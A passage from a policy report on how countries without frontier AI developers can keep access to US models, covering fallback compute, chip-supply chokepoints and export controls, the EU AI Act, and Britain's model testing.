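| 90% and 50% | $13.5 million | $5.6 million |
| 60% and 0% | $8.1 million | $8.1 million |

In the top row, the fallback saves about $14.2 million. If keeping the hardware ready costs an extra $10 million a year, one organisation should pay for it only if it thinks the chance of such a cut-off is at least 70 percent each year. If ten similar organisations share the hardware, a 7 percent chance is enough, but they would have to take turns using it because all ten would lose the closed model at once. The savings from sharing are a reason for a government or a group of neighbouring countries to organise the fallback instead of leaving it to each company.

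As the bottom row shows, domestic computers don't help with work that only a frontier model can do unless the developer allows its model to run on them. A developer might agree to install a model in a secure foreign data centre for a defence ministry, as Leicht suggests. The model would be harder to switch off from California, but the developer would face a greater risk of theft, and the US government could forbid the arrangement or stop updates.

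Britain has bought many of these layers. It has committed £2 billion to public computing, has a respected testing institute, and is backing its own AI companies. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster uses some 25 to 35 times as much. Britain still lost access to Fable in June, along with everyone else. Domestic hardware can also create new dependencies. An index by the Center for a New American Security, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, found foreign partners in about 70 percent of national AI projects, and most of those partners were American.

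Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that June was an aberration and that countries could waste money preparing for a repeat. They reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 and Kessler's testimony support this claim, although neither involved another worldwide shutdown. A modest fallback seems worth buying even if a repeat is fairly unlikely, since a country can also use the hardware for everyday work and for data it doesn't want to send abroad.

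### Tiered access

Tiered access would limit foreign use of the best models to trusted users. Woodward and Rogoyski propose preserving access for allied cyber security agencies, operators of power grids and other critical systems, and teams responding to attacks, even when Washington restricts everybody else. This is probably the easiest concession for allies to win, because it addresses the security concern directly. Attackers could use a model to find flaws in a power grid, so the grid's operator needs the model to find them first.

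Glasswing already works somewhat like this, and the 26 June exemption showed that Washington could approve a list of users within two weeks, but that list was American. An allied power company would need a place on it before a crisis. It would also need to be able to read the criteria, and the August framework is unpublished. Access for a few security agencies also does not help the ordinary companies that use Fable to write software.

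Tiers could also make the next ban easier to impose. To run them, Anthropic would need to know each user's country and organisation. With that information it could obey an order to block foreigners without also blocking Americans, and *H* would fall almost to zero. Washington could cut off one country during a trade dispute and leave its neighbours connected. Those neighbours would have less reason to protest, much as South Africa has little to gain from fighting for Colombia's access to lenacapavir.

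An ally could still reasonably accept a place in the top tier, since refusing it would leave its hospitals and power companies with weaker defences. But it would give up the protection it had in June, when Washington could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. To replace that protection, it would need another way to ensure that a cut-off would harm the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan may have one, because American developers depend on chips that their companies help to make.

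## Do countries that supply the chip industry have leverage over compute export controls?

No country can make the chips for a frontier model alone. American companies design most of them, but the factories, machines, chemicals and memory come largely from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In principle, those four could withhold supplies if the United States cut off access to its models. All four lost access to Fable in June along with everybody else, and there is no public sign that any of them threatened to withhold supplies in response.

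### How an AI chip gets made

Engineers, usually at Nvidia, design AI chips with mostly American software. A factory called a fab then builds the chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer, the fab coats the disc with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens under light, and a lithography machine projects that layer's pattern onto the coating. The fab then washes off the soft parts, etches the pattern into the material underneath and strips the remaining coating.

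Printing finer circuits on a chip requires light with a shorter wavelength. The Dutch company ASML makes deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of 13.5 nanometres. The most advanced chips need EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, writes in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors that direct the light in EUV machines, and puts ASML's output at about 70 of these machines a year.

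The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Finally, somebody has to install thousands of processors in a data centre, which takes land, money and a lot of electricity. The shares below are rough industry estimates for 2025.

| What the industry needs | Who supplies it | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Japanese chemical companies | About 90 percent |
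| EUV lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100 percent |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About 80 percent |
| Sites with power and capital | Many countries, including the Gulf states | No dominant supplier |

Memory is already scarce, and *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a broad expectation that the shortage will last well into the 2030s. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck by 2030, and says energy may offer middle powers their highest potential leverage.

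Supplying electricity to AI developers probably doesn't give any single country much leverage, because a developer that can't get power in Abu Dhabi can look in Canada, Sweden or Finland. The Netherlands has a stronger position because chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML, a Dutch company.

### From the diffusion rule to the rule of November 2026

The American rule of January 2025, known as the AI diffusion rule, sorted the world into three tiers:

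- Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. They included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE, each had a cap equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and approved data centre companies had separate, larger limits.
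- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost nothing.

The four main chip suppliers were all in the top tier. Taiwan is not a formal American ally, so its factories probably helped it get there. But supplying the industry was neither necessary nor enough for a place in that tier. New Zealand was included without any comparable chokepoint, while Singapore had a cap even though it makes chips on a large scale.

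In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and America's partners. It promised a replacement, but for the next year and a half other countries had to rely on individual licences and deals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's policy in this period "inconsistent and mercurial". The administration relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 percent tariff on them, while members of Congress pushed for tighter rules.

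A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the unused category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of concern about smuggling to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States can be exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company in the same city would need one.

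The rule also covers remote use. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

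A country that wants to change these terms may struggle to find the right official. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

The United States has also organised its suppliers through Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain that the State Department launched in December 2025. Its signatories include Japan, South Korea and Britain, and the UAE joined in January 2026. The declaration is not binding and does not guarantee anyone chips or models.

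### What the Dutch got for going along

The best evidence on chokepoints comes from a dispute over who could sell to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. This mattered a great deal to ASML, which sold China many DUV immersion machines. (It had never shipped its EUV machines there.)

In January 2023 the Dutch government agreed to restrict exports of the most advanced DUV machines, and published the controls that June. In July Japan began restricting exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 Washington claimed jurisdiction over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, which returned licensing decisions to Dutch officials.

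Dylan interviewed former US and Dutch officials about whether ASML had given the Dutch any bargaining power. At first sight, it had. American companies accepted restrictions first, which one US official publicly called a "down payment". Dutch controls came months after the deal, and the Dutch government kept issuing licences in the meantime. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

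The interviews suggest that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. When American officials found out how many machines ASML was shipping, they objected, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024. The United States also would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking.

Washington also had a stronger option, the foreign direct product rule, which it chose not to use at first. The rule lets it require a licence for a foreign-made item if American technology or software helped to produce it. One former official called this a "pistol on the table". Those who explained the delay mentioned the value of alliances and the risk that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, but no former American official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

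Former officials may exaggerate how free they were to act, and "we should have gone faster" is easy to say afterwards. But Dutch and American interviewees broadly agreed that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. The Netherlands did benefit from cooperating. When Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls, but it did not exempt exports from South Korea or Taiwan.

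### Better terms in 2026, up to a point

American toolmakers remained unhappy because they could not service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still could. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this difference a major gap. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act to close it. The bill's original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026) gave allied countries 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones, including a policy of refusing licences. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

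Dutch ministers repeatedly went to Washington to argue against the bill, and TrendForce reported heavy lobbying with limited chances of success. In November, the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

The suppliers won some changes. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a narrower version that still required licences for servicing but dropped the policy of refusing them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package. ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, which is better than a complete ban. The bill, which was not yet law, kept the 150-day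 deadline and the principle that Washington decides.

It is hard to say how much of this the Dutch achieved, because American buyers also had reasons to want a softer bill. CSIS warns that an abrupt loss of ASML tools or servicing would cut output at China's two main memory makers and raise prices for everyone, including American data centres. ASML, out of self-interest, also argued against the restrictions, saying they would make Chinese companies develop competing machines faster.

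The Dutch also used their influence to protect ASML's sales to China, not to bargain for access to American chips or models. Even a complete victory over the MATCH Act would therefore have left them exposed to another order like the one in June.

The best-known concession Taiwan won in this period also came with conditions. TSMC used to have open-ended permission to send American equipment to its factory in Nanjing, but Washington withdrew it at the end of 2025. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) reports that TSMC received an annual licence instead. Samsung and SK Hynix, which also have factories in China, moved to annual licences too. These licences let TSMC keep its Nanjing factory running and spare all three companies from needing a separate licence for each supplier. But the companies have to reapply every year, and Washington can refuse.

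### The Gulf buys its way in

The Gulf states had cheap energy, money and a willingness to build quickly, but no machine or chemical to withhold. In May 2025, days after the diffusion rule was withdrawn, the UAE and the United States announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. News reports described a preliminary agreement that could let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about 7 percent of that yearly figure, and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance. American companies operating in the Gulf could apply for their own licences.

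Chatham House treats the UAE as a good example of what it calls alignment, in which a country commits to one superpower in return for preferential treatment. It says the UAE used its capital, energy and location to become "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The UAE did do well compared with the diffusion rule's cap of 50,000 chips over three years. But the chips, the cloud companies and the models are all American, and the UAE's compute deal, the most ambitious in the world, did not exempt Emirati users from the June ban on models.

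### Does a chokepoint secure access to models?

Winter-Levy and co-authors think finding a chokepoint is valuable in nearly every future they consider, and most valuable in the worst ones. A chokepoint can be useful even if the country would never withhold the supply, as long as it makes Washington reluctant to cut that country off. Chatham House recommends that countries concentrate on one or two specialities, block foreign takeovers of important companies, and trade what they make for long-term access to models.

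Leicht wants European countries to go further and make deals directly with American companies. A country would host data centres for American developers and require them in return to sell there any model they sell in the United States. If Washington later tried to cut that country off, the developers would lobby for an exemption to protect their investments. Leicht also argues that European factories and industrial data will become more valuable as AI improves, because somebody still has to test and build whatever the models design.

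Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects Leicht's plan in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026). The main question there is who controls the combined system, and who gets the profits, once an American model runs inside a European factory. Europe already depends on American cloud companies, and Caffarra sees the plan as "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure.

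The disagreement is easier to assess by adding the possibility of a stoppage to the inequality for the June ban, which set the harm Washington expected from foreign access (*K*) against lost sales (*C*), disruption at home (*H*) and damage to alliances (*D*). If *S* is the harm that a stoppage would do to the United States, and *q* is the probability Washington gives it, the ban makes sense only if

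*K* > *C* + *H* + *D* + *qS*

*S* depends mainly on how long the supply would take to replace. The probability *q* depends on how much the supplier would hurt itself, how much American technology its product contains, and whether it relies on the United States for its defence.

ASML's *S* is very large. American and European companies began serious work on EUV in the 1990s and spent tens of billions of dollars before it worked. Canon has a rival method that stamps circuits onto silicon, but it has not yet solved the problem of the stamps wearing out. Developers are still using gains in algorithmic efficiency to train bigger models, and there is no glut of advanced chips. Chatham House's commentary on export controls argues that chips are a weaker chokepoint than they used to be because better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and over a decade that may be right.

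Data centre sites are much easier to replace. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. An American company can choose another country before construction begins, which supports Caffarra's objection. The host's position improves once the buildings are full of expensive chips, which would be slow and costly to move. Industry protests helped end the diffusion rule, which is some evidence for Leicht's lobbying argument. But in that case chip companies were defending their own sales. A developer whose foreign data centre mainly served customers back home could keep using it during a ban on foreign access, so it might not lobby very hard.

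Repeatedly restricting exports also shortens the time buyers need to replace a supplier. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that South Korea responded by building up its own producers. A threat to withhold Japanese photoresist would still have one advantage, because the chemical spoils within months and chipmakers can't stockpile it for long.

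The problem for most suppliers is that they depend on American technology. ASML gets its light sources from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego and some of its measuring equipment from San Jose, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American tools. Washington could therefore stop production at any of these companies, probably before their own governments' restrictions had much effect.

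Security dependence further reduces *q*. The Netherlands relies on NATO, and Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops. Taiwan needs American weapons and perhaps American forces to deter China, so an embargo on the United States would be extremely risky for it. The Gulf states also rely on American protection. These governments have much more to lose than Indonesia did when it withheld its virus samples.

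Caffarra's argument is about hosting data centres and sharing industrial data, but the Dutch experience with lithography gives it some support. ASML brought the Netherlands jobs and tax revenue, but also years of American pressure over what the company could sell to China. Europe would not necessarily be safer without ASML, because a country with no chokepoint faces the same American controls with nothing to offer in return.

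### A Dutch stoppage, month by month

Suppose Washington cuts the Netherlands off from the best American models, and the Dutch government responds by stopping all exports of EUV machines until Washington restores access. It still allows ASML to service machines already in use, so they keep running. ASML would otherwise ship 70 EUV machines a year, or about six a month.

The rest of the example uses rough or invented figures. Each machine sells for $250 million, and chipmakers already have 350 of them. A new machine takes six months to install and test, and the first chips made with it take another five months to reach a data centre. Chipmakers have no spare machines, and every machine contributes equally to output.

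| Time since the stoppage began | ASML's lost or delayed sales | Shortfall in advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $1.5 billion | None |
| 12 months | $17.5 billion | Less than 2 percent |
| 23 months | $33.5 billion | About 17 percent |

The shortfall at 23 months arises because chipmakers would have missed a year of deliveries, or 70 of the 420 machines they would otherwise have been using. It would be a serious problem for American AI developers, who need more chips each year. But their existing data centres would keep working, and for most of the first year they would get all the chips they had expected.

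ASML would suffer much sooner. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's sales in China are at risk. If that is the roughly 20 percent of this year's sales that ASML expects from China, its total sales are about $45 billion, and a year without EUV sales would cost it nearly two-fifths of that. ASML paid its suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, €16 billion in 2024, and they would soon be affected too. Dutch companies would lose access to the American models on the first day.

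This assumes that Washington does nothing else. It could stop Cymer from shipping light sources, and ASML could not then build new EUV machines even if the Dutch changed their minds. It could also raise tariffs or reduce military cooperation. The Dutch government would have to explain to voters why it was accepting these losses to regain access to a better coding assistant.

Share prices would react before chip supplies did, because investors in Nvidia and the big cloud companies would expect the later shortage. A sharp fall in the stock market might put more pressure on the White House than a year without new machines. Washington would also have to consider that the Dutch might stop ASML from servicing the machines chipmakers already have. Those machines need ASML's parts and engineers, and some of the engineers' skills come only from experience. Without servicing, output could begin to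 fall within weeks or months.

This is why *q* doesn't have to be large. If advanced AI chips were worth $400 billion a year (also an invented figure), a 17 percent shortfall would cost $67 billion a year, and avoiding even a 1 percent chance of that would be worth $670 million a year. The former officials in Dylan's interviews gave no sign that they had considered even a small chance of Dutch retaliation. A Dutch government that wanted Washington to consider it would have to prepare for a dispute, for instance by helping ASML find replacements for American parts, but those preparations could themselves provoke Washington.

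A group of supplier countries might withstand retaliation better than one country alone. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints, including Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, in return for access to frontier models. This would cost far less than building rival models. But ASML's main EUV customers include TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. A Dutch stoppage would delay their new factories first and reduce the supply of chips in California only months later, so the Taiwanese and South Korean governments would probably be the first to ask the Dutch government to end it.

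## Can countries without frontier developers set AI safety standards?

The Dutch government could slow the supply of AI chips by withholding ASML's machines, but only after a year or more and at great cost to the company. The European Union can put pressure on American AI developers sooner, because it sets the conditions for selling to its 450 million people. Britain's market is much smaller, but its government testers are skilled enough that American developers have let them examine new models before release. Neither market rules nor testing would have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, but both offer some say over how safe the models are. That matters to countries that face the risks whether or not they can buy the models.

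### How one market's rules can spread

A government can require safety measures from any company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based. The company will usually follow the rule everywhere if making a separate version for that market would cost more. Legal scholars call this the Brussels Effect. The standard example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems for people outside the EU.

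Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of *M* in the EU. Obeying a new rule costs *E* for its European business, and a further *X* if it obeys the rule in the rest of the world too. Keeping a separate European version costs *V*. The developer follows the rule everywhere if

*X* < *V* and *E* + *X* < *M*

It makes a European version if *V* is less than *X* and *E* + *V* is less than *M*. If neither choice is profitable, it stops selling in Europe. The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars, with *M* at 1,000.

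| Rule | *E* | *X* | *V* | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give regulators a risk report | 5 | 10 | 0 | Report in Europe only |
| Train the model not to help with weapons | 50 | 20 | 300 | Change the model everywhere |
| Refuse a popular but risky kind of request | 40 | 400 | 10 | Add a filter for Europeans |
| Pay for any harm that users cause | 1,200 | 4,000 | 10 | Leave Europe |

Only the rule about training spreads beyond the country that sets it, because training is expensive and a developer wants to do it once. A filter that checks requests and answers sits outside the trained model, so it is much easier to vary. Anthropic similarly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day with different safeguards.

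Developers could also realistically leave Europe out. Meta's licence for Llama 4 already does, though data protection law may have been a bigger reason than safety duties.

### What the EU can enforce

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires all developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models. Developers whose models carry "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations, but the developer can try to prove otherwise.

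Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. The developer must also reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers risks including major accidents, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It also sets deadlines for incident reports, which Article 55 requires only "without undue delay".

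The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta still has to obey Article 55, but it can do so in another way. Signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance either. Schwab and colleagues explain that developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also deleted the Commission's power to extend a code to every company. The most detailed safety rules therefore apply only to companies that agreed to them.

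| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models released since August 2025 | In force, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for older models | Developers have until August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Delayed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

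The delays come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place and expanded the AI Office's role by having some companies report incidents directly to it instead of to national authorities.

The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how firmly the Commission will use them.

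Europe also has less leverage over a developer that does little business there. A Chinese company can put its model's weights online and earn almost nothing from European customers, so a ban on its sales would cost it little. Europeans could still get copies of the model elsewhere.

### Do EU rules change models elsewhere?

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can vary their AI compliance by market, which they couldn't do with data protection. They can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures, and give everyone else the minimum. Running two tiers is cheap because the company has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

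Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. If customising a model for each market costs too much, the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may require changing the model. But Christoph thinks EU requirements could shape practice for these models only if the EU specifies them early enough. If a rule arrived after training, a developer would probably add a filter for Europe rather than pay to retrain the model.

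Testing can have effects abroad even when the paperwork stays in Europe. If a test done for the AI Office shows that a model helps users make a pathogen, the developer knows the model is dangerous wherever it is used. It may fix the model for everyone, because it would struggle to explain to an American court why it had protected only Europeans.

It is much harder to show that this has happened. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, and the code was partly a record of what the leading developers already did. Its main effect so far may be to make it harder for signatories to drop those practices when competition gets tougher. That would be valuable, but nobody can easily tell which safety tests a company would have skipped without the code.

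### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The EU could have more influence if other markets had similar rules, since a developer would then have to make a separate version for each market or one that satisfies them all. For Schwab and colleagues' study of existing rules, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, between 8 June and 30 July 2026.

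They recorded provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models and checking claims about them, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original legal texts and had outside experts check the results for every jurisdiction. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing.

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. (France and Germany are among the ten, but EU law binds companies there.)

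The gap is clearest in testing. The study found 136 provisions on testing. Six are in binding law, and only four of those require anyone to carry out an evaluation. In 90 of the 136, the organisation responsible for a model or system can check its own work.

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty, but it only requires companies to try to get high-impact AI certified before offering it, so the abstract is close to right. The researchers also found no binding duty in force outside the EU for developers to report serious AI incidents.

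Even the EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions that define the riskiest models by computing power, disagree on which ones to cover. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and also requires that a model be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's.

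Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that would put binding testing duties on developers, but none has passed. Two experts on Chile told the researchers they expected its bill to go no further in its present form. The market route would also be harder for these countries than for the EU. If *M* in Kenya is $5 million, a developer would leave rather than accept a duty that costs $10 million.

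A country can start with a smaller version of the market route by setting conditions for what its own government buys. Japan has a guideline that requires companies selling generative AI to the state to pass tests before release and again after major updates. The guideline isn't formally law, but a Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

That example shows a limit of the 22 percent figure, which measures legal form and not what companies do. The researchers also acknowledge that they based their four areas partly on the EU's own Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They left out defence and national security rules. Because they chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, the percentages don't describe the rest of the world.

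### Is it realistic to regulate frontier AI from abroad?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build their models. Legally, the EU only sets conditions for market entry. But if a developer has to change its training to enter a market it can't ignore, Leicht says, the EU is in effect regulating development, and Washington will treat it that way.

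Leicht accepts that the code's safety and security chapter is a very effective tool for implementing the Act, but objects that it will fail once it becomes burdensome, because developers will ask the American government to protect them. The EU established the GDPR while few politicians were paying attention, so companies had adapted before serious opposition formed, but AI is now far too prominent for that to happen again.

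For example, a developer with worldwide revenue of $60 billion (an invented figure) faces a maximum fine of $1.8 billion. If it sees a 10 percent chance of that fine, breaking the rules has an expected cost of $180 million a year, so it should accept the training rule in the table, which costs $70 million. If American pressure cuts the chance to 1 percent, the expected cost falls to $18 million, and ignoring the rule becomes cheaper than following it, even though the law has not changed.

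The calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, and a European bank may refuse to buy one whose developer is openly breaking the law. But the calculation supports Leicht's claim that a rule can look strong as long as it requires what companies were going to do anyway.

Leicht also doubts that the EU has gained much. California's Senate Bill 53 already makes large developers disclose safety information, and Leicht isn't sure how much more the European rules reveal. But a company that must already do similar work in California has less reason to fight Brussels over it. The two laws still differ in which harms they cover, so one set of documents won't satisfy both.

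Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments have already made the change Leicht recommends. They mainly regulate how public bodies, banks and online platforms use AI, and leave its development alone. This weakens Leicht's claim that middle powers are wasting their influence on foreign developers, since few outside the EU have tried to influence them.

Rules for users can't deal with every danger, though. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce them, so a country that regulates only users can act only after somebody has made the material.

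Leicht thinks these countries should spend more on defences against misuse and on managing the economic effects of AI. They could do that and still support the EU's rules, but Leicht thinks the two compete for money, staff and credibility. Washington may be less receptive to a request for model access from a government that has just asked it to accept foreign safety rules. The EU has enough officials to work on both. Leicht's advice is more convincing for a smaller country with one serious request to make.

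### Britain's early look at new models

British law does not require AI developers to submit their models for testing. Instead, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, offers expertise that developers want. Its staff try to break a model's safeguards, measure how well the model can carry out cyber attacks, and test how much more a person can do with it than without it. Bloomberg has called the institute the world's best-funded government AI body.

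Developers get free testing from people with security knowledge they may lack. Britain learns about new dangers before the public can use the model, so it has time to warn hospitals and power companies. It also gets access that most countries don't, as it did with Anthropic's first Mythos model. But Britain's institute can't stop a release or order a change. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven of the jurisdictions in their study have a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's can act on what it finds.

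Britain's dependence on goodwill became obvious on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A Reuters article, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), says Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

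*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and said only American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model.

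On 11 October, less than three weeks after Politico reported the request, The Telegraph said the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the reversal. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays The Telegraph's explanation that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes.

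This is better evidence of allied influence than anything from June, when Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. But the American agencies may simply have finished their tests. Britain also asked for much less this time. Washington gives up little by letting a few dozen government scientists examine a model, and they might find a flaw that American testers missed.

The United States needs British testers less than it used to. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the U.S. government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. If American agencies can do the same work first, they can replace British expertise. AISI can keep its place by finding things the Americans don't, but it has to do so with every new model.

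Britain can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission. The White House's planned security review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Britain's access is therefore most secure for open-weight models, which are usually some months behind the best models.

The British government is also turning to legislation, though mostly not to regulate developers. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Because those operators are in Britain, they have to obey British law even if the US government objects to it.

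### Trade pressure on digital rules

Leicht expects American developers to turn to their government for help against foreign rules, and technology companies already do. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive think tank, cites a study that found ten industry groups had filed 260 complaints with American trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Limits on sending data abroad drew the most complaints, followed by taxes on digital services and rules for cloud computing. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among the main targets. Few of these rules are about AI safety, but they affect many of the same companies.

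Canada scrapped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil that covered both digital trade and intellectual property protection. That December it named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI, that might face restrictions in the United States because of the EU's treatment of American technology firms.

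The methods resemble those used against Thailand, which was put on a watch list and lost trade benefits after issuing its drug licences. The European Commission once backed such pressure on South Africa and now faces similar pressure itself.

Governments have a harder time justifying a firm stand on AI safety than on a drug licence. Colombia could weigh the cost of retaliation against savings of about $59 million a year on one HIV drug. The EU can't put a comparable figure on a safety test, because the benefit is preventing an accident that may never happen, and much of that benefit goes to people outside Europe. The EU also has a lot of trade at risk. It sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add roughly €5 billion a year in duties, some of which American buyers would pay.

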